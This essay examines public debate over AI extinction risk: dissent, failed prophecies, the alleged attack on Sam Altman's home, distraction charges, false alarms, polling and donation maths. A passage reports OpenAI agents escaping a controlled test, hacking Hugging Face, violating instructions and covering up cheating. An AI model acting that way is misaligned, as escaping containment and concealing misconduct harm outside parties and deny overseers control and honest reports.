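Funders have also paid for criticism of their own views. In 2022 a contest within the effective altruism movement offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement's ideas and organisations. The next year Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two top prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for arguing that interest rates gave no sign that investors expected transformative AI within 30 years.

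This is good evidence that the community tolerates dissent, but it is easier for an outside economist to win a prize than for a junior employee to tell a manager that the timelines are wrong. Taylor waited about four years to publish her account, partly because she was afraid, and published it only after someone had written about Leverage. Published estimates can also vary widely even when people defer to others, if each well-known figure has followers who copy their number. An anonymous survey could ask staff how comfortable they would be telling colleagues that they had halved their p(doom), and how comfortable they would be saying they had doubled it.

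### When the date passes

In mid-2025, Valentine suggested that the community agree to pause and seriously rethink its focus on doom if the situation felt much the same in January 2028. He called this a "stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far. He worried that the danger always seems to be growing but never arrives, and suspected that some people were projecting old emotional pain onto a real problem. He was unsure about this explanation and acknowledged that it would be hard to disprove.

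The first reply objected to the date, because most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely and didn't expect anything terrible by 2028. *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario that Valentine had in mind, had a shorter timeline than most forecasts, and the commenter recalled that even its team thought 2029 more likely than 2027. If nothing terrible happened by the end of 2028, that would therefore be weak evidence against the views of most people Valentine hoped to persuade.

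It is also hard to say what would count as quiet. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI capabilities are advancing alarmingly fast, and that superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year. Valentine could see this as the familiar danger that is always about to arrive, while Mowshowitz could point to the progress. To settle this, they would have to agree in advance on what each expects to see by 2028, which Valentine asked people to do.

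People can keep moving a predicted date in good faith. An 80% chance of extinction within 20 years works out to about 7.7% a year if the risk is constant. At that rate, the chance of extinction within the next nine years or so is always about even, however many years have already passed. Someone with this estimate could say "probably within nine years" in 2027 and again in 2037, and be right both times. But they should become less sure of the 7.7% as the years pass. If it were correct, there would be a 45% chance of surviving ten years and only a 20% chance of surviving 20. Someone who never lowers their estimate after decades of survival needs to explain what new evidence has kept it up.

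A famous book has led many people to expect such a group to become more fervent when its prediction fails. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group near Chicago whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. Observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when no flood came, the committed members kept their belief and began to seek publicity and converts. The psychologists argued that winning converts reduced the discomfort of having been wrong.

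Thomas Kelly disputed this in 2025 in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, using papers from Festinger's archive that had only recently become available. He argues that the group had tried to win converts well before the date, and that it soon broke up and gave up its belief afterwards. He also found that the researchers had interfered a good deal. Riecken, for example, acted as a spiritual authority within the group. If Kelly is right, the book's most famous finding is false, and even if he is only partly right, the observers were influencing the behaviour they claimed to observe. (Martin's own later life is a complication, since she went on claiming to receive spiritual messages for decades.)

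A single group cannot show how groups in general respond to a failed prophecy. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many left the movement, but some who stayed went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. Historians also hear much more about groups that survive a failed prophecy than about those that quietly disband. Most people who fear AI give probabilities spread over many years, so there is no single day on which their prediction would fail. For the AI safety community, the record of its own forecasts will be more informative than evidence from a 1950s flying saucer group.

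### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an exterior gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. No one was injured, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

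The strongest evidence about his motive is a document that police say he was carrying. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the document called for killing AI executives and investors, and in it he admitted trying to kill Altman. OPB reports that it also discussed "our impending extinction". These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent. In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to charges including attempted murder (Associated Press, 2026).

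Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Cites Mental Crisis in Altman Case* (2026) reports that the district attorney said the defendant had tried to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI, while the defence said he was in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best". At a hearing in July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

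Both explanations could be true. Psychosis can make a person act on an idea they would otherwise only write about, and a belief about AI can determine whom they attack. If the document is genuine, the belief almost certainly influenced his choice of target. It is much harder to tell whether he would have become violent without it, because someone in an acute crisis might have fixed on a different threat. It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him.

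Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a blog in the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book about how superintelligent AI could kill everyone, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Altman at first connected the attack with a recent critical profile of himself instead, according to The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam Altman's home* (2026).

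Lehane's claim is hard to dismiss completely. If millions of people hear that a few executives are about to kill their families, one of them may decide that violence is self-defence. But the warning doesn't imply that violence would work. Burning an executive's gate doesn't stop the company, let alone its competitors, from training models, and an attack makes it easier to dismiss peaceful critics. Yudkowsky had warned against desperate schemes of this kind. Even if warnings slightly raise the chance of an attack, keeping quiet about a real danger could lead to many more deaths. The risk of an attack is a reason to describe opponents carefully and to say clearly that violence is wrong, but not to hide an honest estimate of the danger.

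Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the attack was condemned by both the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The suspect had belonged to PauseAI's online chat server. According to The Decoder, he wrote there in early December that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. (Fox 11 dates his activity on the server to two years before the attack.) PauseAI later removed him. The warning shows that the group opposed violence before it had any reason to worry about publicity, though the moderator could learn little from such an ambiguous message.

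### Other cases and the missing rate

In November 2025 Stop AI, a group that holds protests at AI companies, announced that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It said it had alerted the police and AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. The group existed because of the belief that AI could kill everyone, but the reported assault happened in a dispute over money.

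The belief's role is harder to identify among the Zizians, a small group that reporters named after the online name of its central figure. Taylor says the group split from the circles around CFAR because it considered them corrupt, and she thinks it attracted people who were unusually afraid of doing wrong. In 2019 police arrested some members who held a masked protest at a CFAR event. Prosecutors have since charged people associated with the group over the killings of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, neither of whom developed AI. Concern about AI helps explain how some members met, but it isn't an established motive for the killings.

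Other incidents may have no connection with the belief. Two days after the Molotov attack, somebody in a car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's house. Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, but gives no motive. Counting this as a second attack by people who fear extinction would double the total when the only evidence is whose house it was.

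Calculating a rate from these cases requires knowing how many people hold the belief. A 2025 estimate put the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 1,100. More than 100,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute statement that year calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, though some of them may not expect extinction. If 53% of American adults think AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, as the YouGov poll suggests, that is about 140 million people. A single attack would be one in 1,100 or one in 140 million, depending on which group it is compared with. One case is also too few to predict with any precision how many to expect, since it is statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 cases over a similar period.

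Nearly all of the activity in this much larger population is peaceful. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that produce media about AI safety, and ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsors popular science videos. Mowshowitz's newsletter mentions a protest at Anthropic and lawsuits intended to make AI companies stop. The belief could still contribute to violence, since a tiny increase in risk among 140 million people could produce several attacks. To detect such an increase, researchers would have to compare believers with people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history who don't expect AI to kill them.

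## Public attention and the credibility of the warnings

People who fear extinction from AI can act on that fear peacefully by warning others. Critics say these warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, and damage the AI safety community's credibility when they seem exaggerated. These two criticisms need different evidence, because a credible warning could still reduce news coverage of deepfakes, while a discredited one may not have distracted anyone.

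### The charge of distraction

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. It called stories about existential risk "fearmongering", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such complaints. Critics argue that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. As a result, they say, biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy get less attention than they deserve.

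Part of this charge concerns what individuals worry about, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that part. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, having registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. (ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.)

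Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how significant their impact would be, depending on the experiment. The extinction headlines made extinction seem more plausible, raising AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

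| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, first or second experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects are increases, but only the +0.18 remains statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The one decrease, −0.42, suggests that reading about extinction made present harms seem less serious, and it only narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment didn't reproduce it, though its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The decrease may have been due to chance, or British participants, who took part only in the second experiment, may have reacted differently.

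In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal impact ratings are odd if participants took "existential" to mean human extinction, since a present harm such as biased software is unjust but far less severe.

The experiments are good evidence about concern, but attention is limited in a way that concern isn't. A participant can rate every danger at ten, while a newspaper has one front page and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Participants also saw only five headlines. Years of coverage might change which experts journalists phone, or which subjects foundations consider fashionable, without making any reader less worried about bias. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future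 Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulation as open questions.

### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

Swoboda and colleagues also judge it largely unsupported that extinction warnings distract institutions. They rely heavily on evidence from Grunewald, who works in AI governance. He examined five kinds of evidence in 2023, after a surge of extinction warnings that spring.

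The first was policy. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which it probably would not have done if extinction had taken over the agenda. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November gives the charge more support, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. Grunewald gave this less weight because an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers.

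He also used a simple statistical model of Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. On Twitter, well-known critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast as before. They didn't seem to have more trouble raising money. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, and ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms that November. Finally, he compared the AI debate with environmentalism, where concern about climate change might have distracted people from air pollution. He found no clear sign that it had, though air pollution could have improved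 even if people were distracted.

All of this evidence comes from a period when ChatGPT had just made AI far more prominent, so work on present harms could have grown and still have grown less than it would have without the extinction warnings. The evidence rules out a collapse in attention to present harms, which some critics seemed to expect, but not a modest loss. Grunewald places himself closer to the existential-risk side, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute. Any bias matters less than it might, because anyone can look up an executive order or a grant.

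*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that the most influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap", in which well-documented harms to society and the environment are overlooked. This could happen even if nobody became less concerned about those harms. If a government staffed an AI institute with specialists in bioweapons and runaway systems, the institute would become good at measuring those dangers, but it might have nobody who could tell whether a welfare office's algorithm was wrongly cutting off payments. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs of this kind exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

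Researchers could look for the gap by counting regulators' specialist staff and legislators' hearings on each subject before and after a surge in warnings. Until they do, the charge remains unproven, though it is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the charge, has since said he was wrong. He thinks the two camps have often benefited from each other's lobbying, despite their reluctance to work together.

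Fear of extinction clearly hasn't replaced Americans' other worries about AI. The autumn of 2026 provided a cruder test of this, because Americans had just heard a great deal about extinction. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of many job losses. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

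### What false alarms do

The second charge is that when people make sacrifices because of a warning and the danger doesn't appear, they give the next warning from that source less weight. People who leave home for a storm that never comes, for example, may stay put after the next warning, which is harmful if that warning is accurate.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes tornadoes a good case for studying whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other factors, they found that a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They had no record of who ignored which warning, so they could only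 infer that ignored warnings explained the extra deaths.

Surveys have weakened that inference. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) questioned 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the local share of warnings that were false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter. Residents had little idea of that share and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. If the false-alarm effect exists, it may depend on people's vague impression of the forecasters rather than on a count of false alarms.

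LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect of false alarms in an experiment. Participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When participants were also given the probability of frost, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

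This supports stating a probability rather than only issuing a warning. But the participants saw what happened after each decision, so they could learn how much weight to give a 30% chance of frost, whereas nobody can get that kind of feedback on a 30% chance of extinction.

Even good forecasters will raise many false alarms when they warn about very large losses. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. It is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5%, so a forecaster should warn people at just over 5%, even though nothing will happen about 19 times out of 20. Extinction is so large a loss that a much smaller chance could justify a warning. An audience that counts every uneventful outcome as a mistake will come to distrust a forecaster who was right to warn them.

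Some warnings look like false alarms because people acted on them and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, and when computers mostly kept working on 1 January, many people decided that the millennium bug had been a hoax.

### How a probability becomes a prediction

Critics already treat a few episodes in AI as false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People still cite GPT-2 as the model that was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI's stated worry wasn't extinction, and a nine-month delay was a modest precaution. But somebody who half-remembers the story may hold it against everyone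 who warns about AI, including researchers with no connection to OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, to allow time to develop safety measures. No leading company announced such a pause, and no catastrophe followed in those six months. The letter hadn't predicted one, but people can easily misremember the six months as the period of danger.

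*AI 2027*, a scenario with a shorter timeline than most forecasts, has a date in its title. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later came to expect slower progress, but in November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, would apparently be happening "in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him among several newly alarmed forecasters. To someone who reads one headline a year, the date just keeps moving, though people who follow the subject closely can see that he is revising an estimate as evidence arrives.

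Retellings sometimes distort a warning within a few weeks. In his resignation post, Jacob Coxon wrote that AI's builders believed it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he later told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that the estimate of a more than 10% chance within ten years came from Evan Hubinger. By October, Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* described a researcher who had resigned saying that AI had "more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity". This attributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon and omits the ten-year period. Anyone who repeats it without the 10% will be reporting that an insider said AI is going to wipe out humanity.

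In 2031, anyone who remembers "by the end of the decade" but forgets "could" will think Coxon was wrong. People can misjudge a whole field in the same way. If five experts each give a 10% chance to a different disaster, and all five have the odds right, there is a 59% chance that none of the disasters happens. If none does, an audience that remembers five predictions of disaster will think all five experts were wrong.

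Careful wording gets a warning less attention now but protects its author's reputation later. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains that a November forecast by Kokotajlo's organisation, and a long post about it by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, bury the danger in dry qualifications. He thinks Hubinger made the opposite mistake by announcing a possible extinction as if it were a fun fact. Wennerberg prefers the clarity of Stop AI's posters, which read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", but these present a possibility as a certainty.

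### A test of messages

Extinction may not be a very effective subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

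Among the themes tested, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last for most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These are reasonable guesses, but the test wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

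The method is useful because it forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but the results are purely relative. A message about extinction could persuade plenty of people and still come last if the others persuade more. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and one message can shift the average. One about a chatbot that had been "a good therapist" until it made its user doubt reality did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health. An unusually good sentence about extinction might have raised the average for that theme.

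The researchers aren't neutral. They work for a campaign agency called Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they would presumably have been pleased to see those warnings do well, which makes the result more believable. But Seismic already favoured everyday concerns because of its earlier polling, and the test supports that strategy.

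Under this strategy, people who worry about extinction would draw attention to jobs and children, the opposite of the distraction they are accused of causing. Both causes might gain if the resulting laws covered both. But members of the public who later learn that extinction was the campaigners' main concern could feel manipulated. An honest warning that people find hard to relate to may damage trust less than a popular one with a hidden purpose.

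### From "doomers" to a national debate

In 2025 the US government treated people who warned of catastrophe as a faction that had lost the argument. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. The same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In August David Sacks, then the White House's leading adviser on AI, said that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas rival companies' models were performing at similar levels. This was a fair point against anyone who thought one company should already have won, but it couldn't refute *AI 2027*, which put its intelligence explosion in 2027.

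Events the following summer gave the warnings some support. OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support tools for controlling the speed of AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

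Safety researchers had warned for years that capable systems might break out of their restrictions in pursuit of a goal. The Hugging Face attack should make people trust them more on that point, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such a system could kill everyone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, accepts that the agents violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating. But it finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. It concludes that software can do terrible damage without having aims of its own. A reader can agree with all of that and still give extinction a very low probability.

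### The Coxon episode

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and his post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in its first two days. Geoffrey Hinton, far more eminent than any of them, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Coxon, aged 27, wasn't making a new argument, so his argument can't explain why his post drew so many more views.

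Lichtenberg offers two explanations. One is that Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI needs. By September, 64% said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that building them rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Coxon's audience was already angry with AI companies, while Hinton's had only just discovered ChatGPT. The other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon is right.

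Attention is easy to confuse with credibility. A person has gained credibility if people give more weight to a claim because that person made it. This depends on whether the person seems honest and knowledgeable, and the Coxon episode affected these two impressions differently.

There is fairly strong evidence that the warnings are honest. Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful or to win regulations that keep competitors out. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He gave up those shares to criticise the company. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who stayed, called his account "broadly accurate". Scott Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that company leaders were giving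 the same warnings before they had companies, and that many worried researchers have no company affiliation.

The warnings have not persuaded everyone. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Arc Digital compares the safety community's confidence to religious devotion and accuses the community of having an unhealthy internal culture. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes social media accounts that accuse former employees and safety organisations of running a paid influence campaign. He argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting these accusations for their own reasons, though he acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. The attack on Sam Altman's home had already given opponents another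 reason to treat the safety community as dangerous.

Coxon's sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but not that he can predict what superintelligent AI will do, and sincere people have often been wrong about the end of the world. Better evidence would have to come from work that outsiders can check. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. In November 2026 they concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially secret. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion therefore had to trust the conclusion of a nonprofit that depends on Anthropic for access.

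Politicians responded quickly. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. A former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty. Elections were eight weeks away and many voters disliked AI, so politicians had a reason to repeat the warning whatever they thought of the people giving it. Their response is therefore not a clear sign of credibility, even though neither Leike nor Sharma had moved anybody in the Senate to act.

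### What the polls measured

Polls after the resignation found strong support for caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed the news about calls for a slowdown, and 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing, while 13% said it would be a bad thing. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too fast. Most people still didn't want to stop developing AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most thought the country needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China.

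These questions measure opinions of AI and the companies that make it, not trust in Coxon, Hinton or the AI safety community. Someone may want to slow AI down because of their electricity bill, for example. It is also unclear how far the warnings changed anyone's opinion. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a difference small enough to be chance. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that favourable views of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% in early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. If the resignation frightened people, the fear may have faded for many of them within a month.

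A pollster could measure credibility by asking the same people, every few months, how much they trust AI company employees, university researchers and campaigners to tell the truth about AI, and how often they think each group gets things right. Asking both questions would separate perceived honesty from perceived competence. The pollster could also show people the same warning attributed to different people, to test whether a safety researcher's name makes it more or less persuasive. If the name makes it less persuasive, safety researchers would do better to let somebody else give the warning.

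For now, the warnings are clearly getting more attention, and they seem to have gained credibility, though only with some people. Mother Jones reports that some industry watchers who used to be sceptical have partly changed their minds. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) suggests that a years-long debate around San Francisco had finally reached the public and policymakers. But when Wennerberg asked at a talk by a left-wing technology critic why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed. Many opponents of AI, an obvious audience for the warnings, apparently still don't take extinction seriously.

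The short deadlines in the November warnings may make this harder. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wrote that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year at perhaps 20%. If he is right, there is still an 80% chance that people will be living as usual in November 2027, and his critics will probably remember the deadline more readily than the odds he gave.

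## Dividing money between AI risk and other causes

Donors who believe the warnings about AI have to decide how much to give to AI safety and how much to other problems, such as malaria. Those who want to do as much good as possible usually compare expected values. A donation's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For work on AI risk, this is the probability of catastrophe, times the share of that risk the work can remove, times the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy.

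### From a probability to a donation

In an example on the Effective Altruism Forum, one donor assumed a 6% chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people, and that the best work on the problem could remove a tenth of that risk. The donor also assumed a 10% chance of identifying the right work and a 10% chance that it would then succeed. Multiplying these numbers gives 480,000 lives saved in expectation. The donor estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, saves a life for about $4,000, so saving 480,000 lives that way would cost $1.92 billion. On these assumptions, the work on AI is the better choice if it costs less than that.

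The least certain number is the share of the risk that work can remove. The first published calculation gave 4.8 million lives. A reader pointed out that it had left out a factor, and that the donor's assumptions at the time, which included a 1% reduction in risk, gave only 48,000. The donor then raised the 1% to 10%, which produced the 480,000, and remarked that a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving the problem felt about as plausible as 1 in 10,000. The reader thought the chance was closer to 1 in 10, which would mean 48 million lives. The answer can therefore vary by a factor of 1,000 even when the probability of catastrophe stays at 6%. Raising that probability to 18.3%, the mean in the AI Impacts survey, would only triple the number of lives.

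The reader also distrusted the method, because someone who splits a claim into enough parts and gives each a reasonable-sounding probability can reach almost any answer. One more factor of 10% would bring the total back to 48,000. The reader also found it odd that the donor saw a 94% chance of no catastrophe but thought almost nothing could be done if there was a problem, since few problems are either trivial or hopeless. The donor wasn't persuaded and still gives to malaria prevention, mainly because even the factors of 10% seemed too optimistic.

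Over-estimating the risk matters only if it changes the decision. If the true probability is 0.2% and a donor believes it is 20%, they over-estimate the expected benefit a hundredfold, assuming they have the other factors right. A donor who thought AI safety was 1,000 times better than bed nets should still choose it after correcting this error, while one who thought it was ten times better should switch. The calculation also covers a whole programme of work, whereas a donor needs to know what their own money would add. The first million dollars for a neglected problem may fund an excellent project, leaving later donors to choose among the remaining projects.

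### What a wrong split costs

A simple model with invented numbers can show how much good is lost when funders divide money badly. Suppose they split a fixed budget between AI safety and one other cause, and each doubling of a cause's money adds the same amount of good. If AI safety has a weight of *w* and the other cause 1 − *w*, giving AI safety a share *x* of the budget produces *w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*) of good. This is highest when *x* equals *w*, so each cause's best share equals its true weight.

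If AI's true share is 30% but funders give it 60%, they have overestimated its odds against the other cause by a factor of 3.5, from 30 to 70 (about 0.43) to 60 to 40 (1.5). The loss is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.184. Cutting the whole budget by about 17% and dividing the rest correctly would produce the same loss, because ln 0.832 is about −0.184.

| AI's true share | Share funders give it | Equivalent waste of the budget |
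|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 2% |
| 30% | 60% | 17% |
| 60% | 30% | 17% |
| 30% | 90% | 64% |
| 3% | 60% | 54% |
| 60% | 3% | 76% |

Small mistakes in dividing a budget waste very little of it, and giving too much to AI risk wastes about as much as giving too little until the mistakes become extreme. Funders who can't decide between giving AI risk 30% and 60% of their budget can give 45%, and will waste less than 5% of the budget whichever share is right.

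Even for moderate mistakes, the symmetry can easily fail, because wasting 17% of a budget does more damage when the budget could have done more good. If AI's true share is 60% because AI safety is more valuable than funders thought, and the other cause's value is unchanged, under-funding AI loses about 1.8 times as much good as over-funding it does in the 30% case.

The result also depends on how the benefit of extra money changes as funding grows. If there are only a few good projects in AI safety, extra money achieves almost nothing and over-funding is the worse mistake. But if the work achieves little until it reaches a certain scale, under-funding can waste everything spent on it. Some projects might also increase the danger, for example by training people who go on to build more capable systems, and then over-funding does harm.

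Funders may be able to correct over-funding of AI safety but not under-funding, because nobody will be left to correct it if it contributes to extinction. If they over-fund AI safety, they can move money back to fighting malaria in ten years, although that won't help the children who have died in the meantime.

### Can a higher risk make prevention less valuable?

The forum donor's calculation counted only people alive today. Many supporters of AI safety also count future generations, because extinction would prevent their lives. This seems to make even a tiny reduction in risk enormously valuable, and more so if the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that a high risk often makes reducing it less valuable, because people saved from one catastrophe would probably die in a later one.

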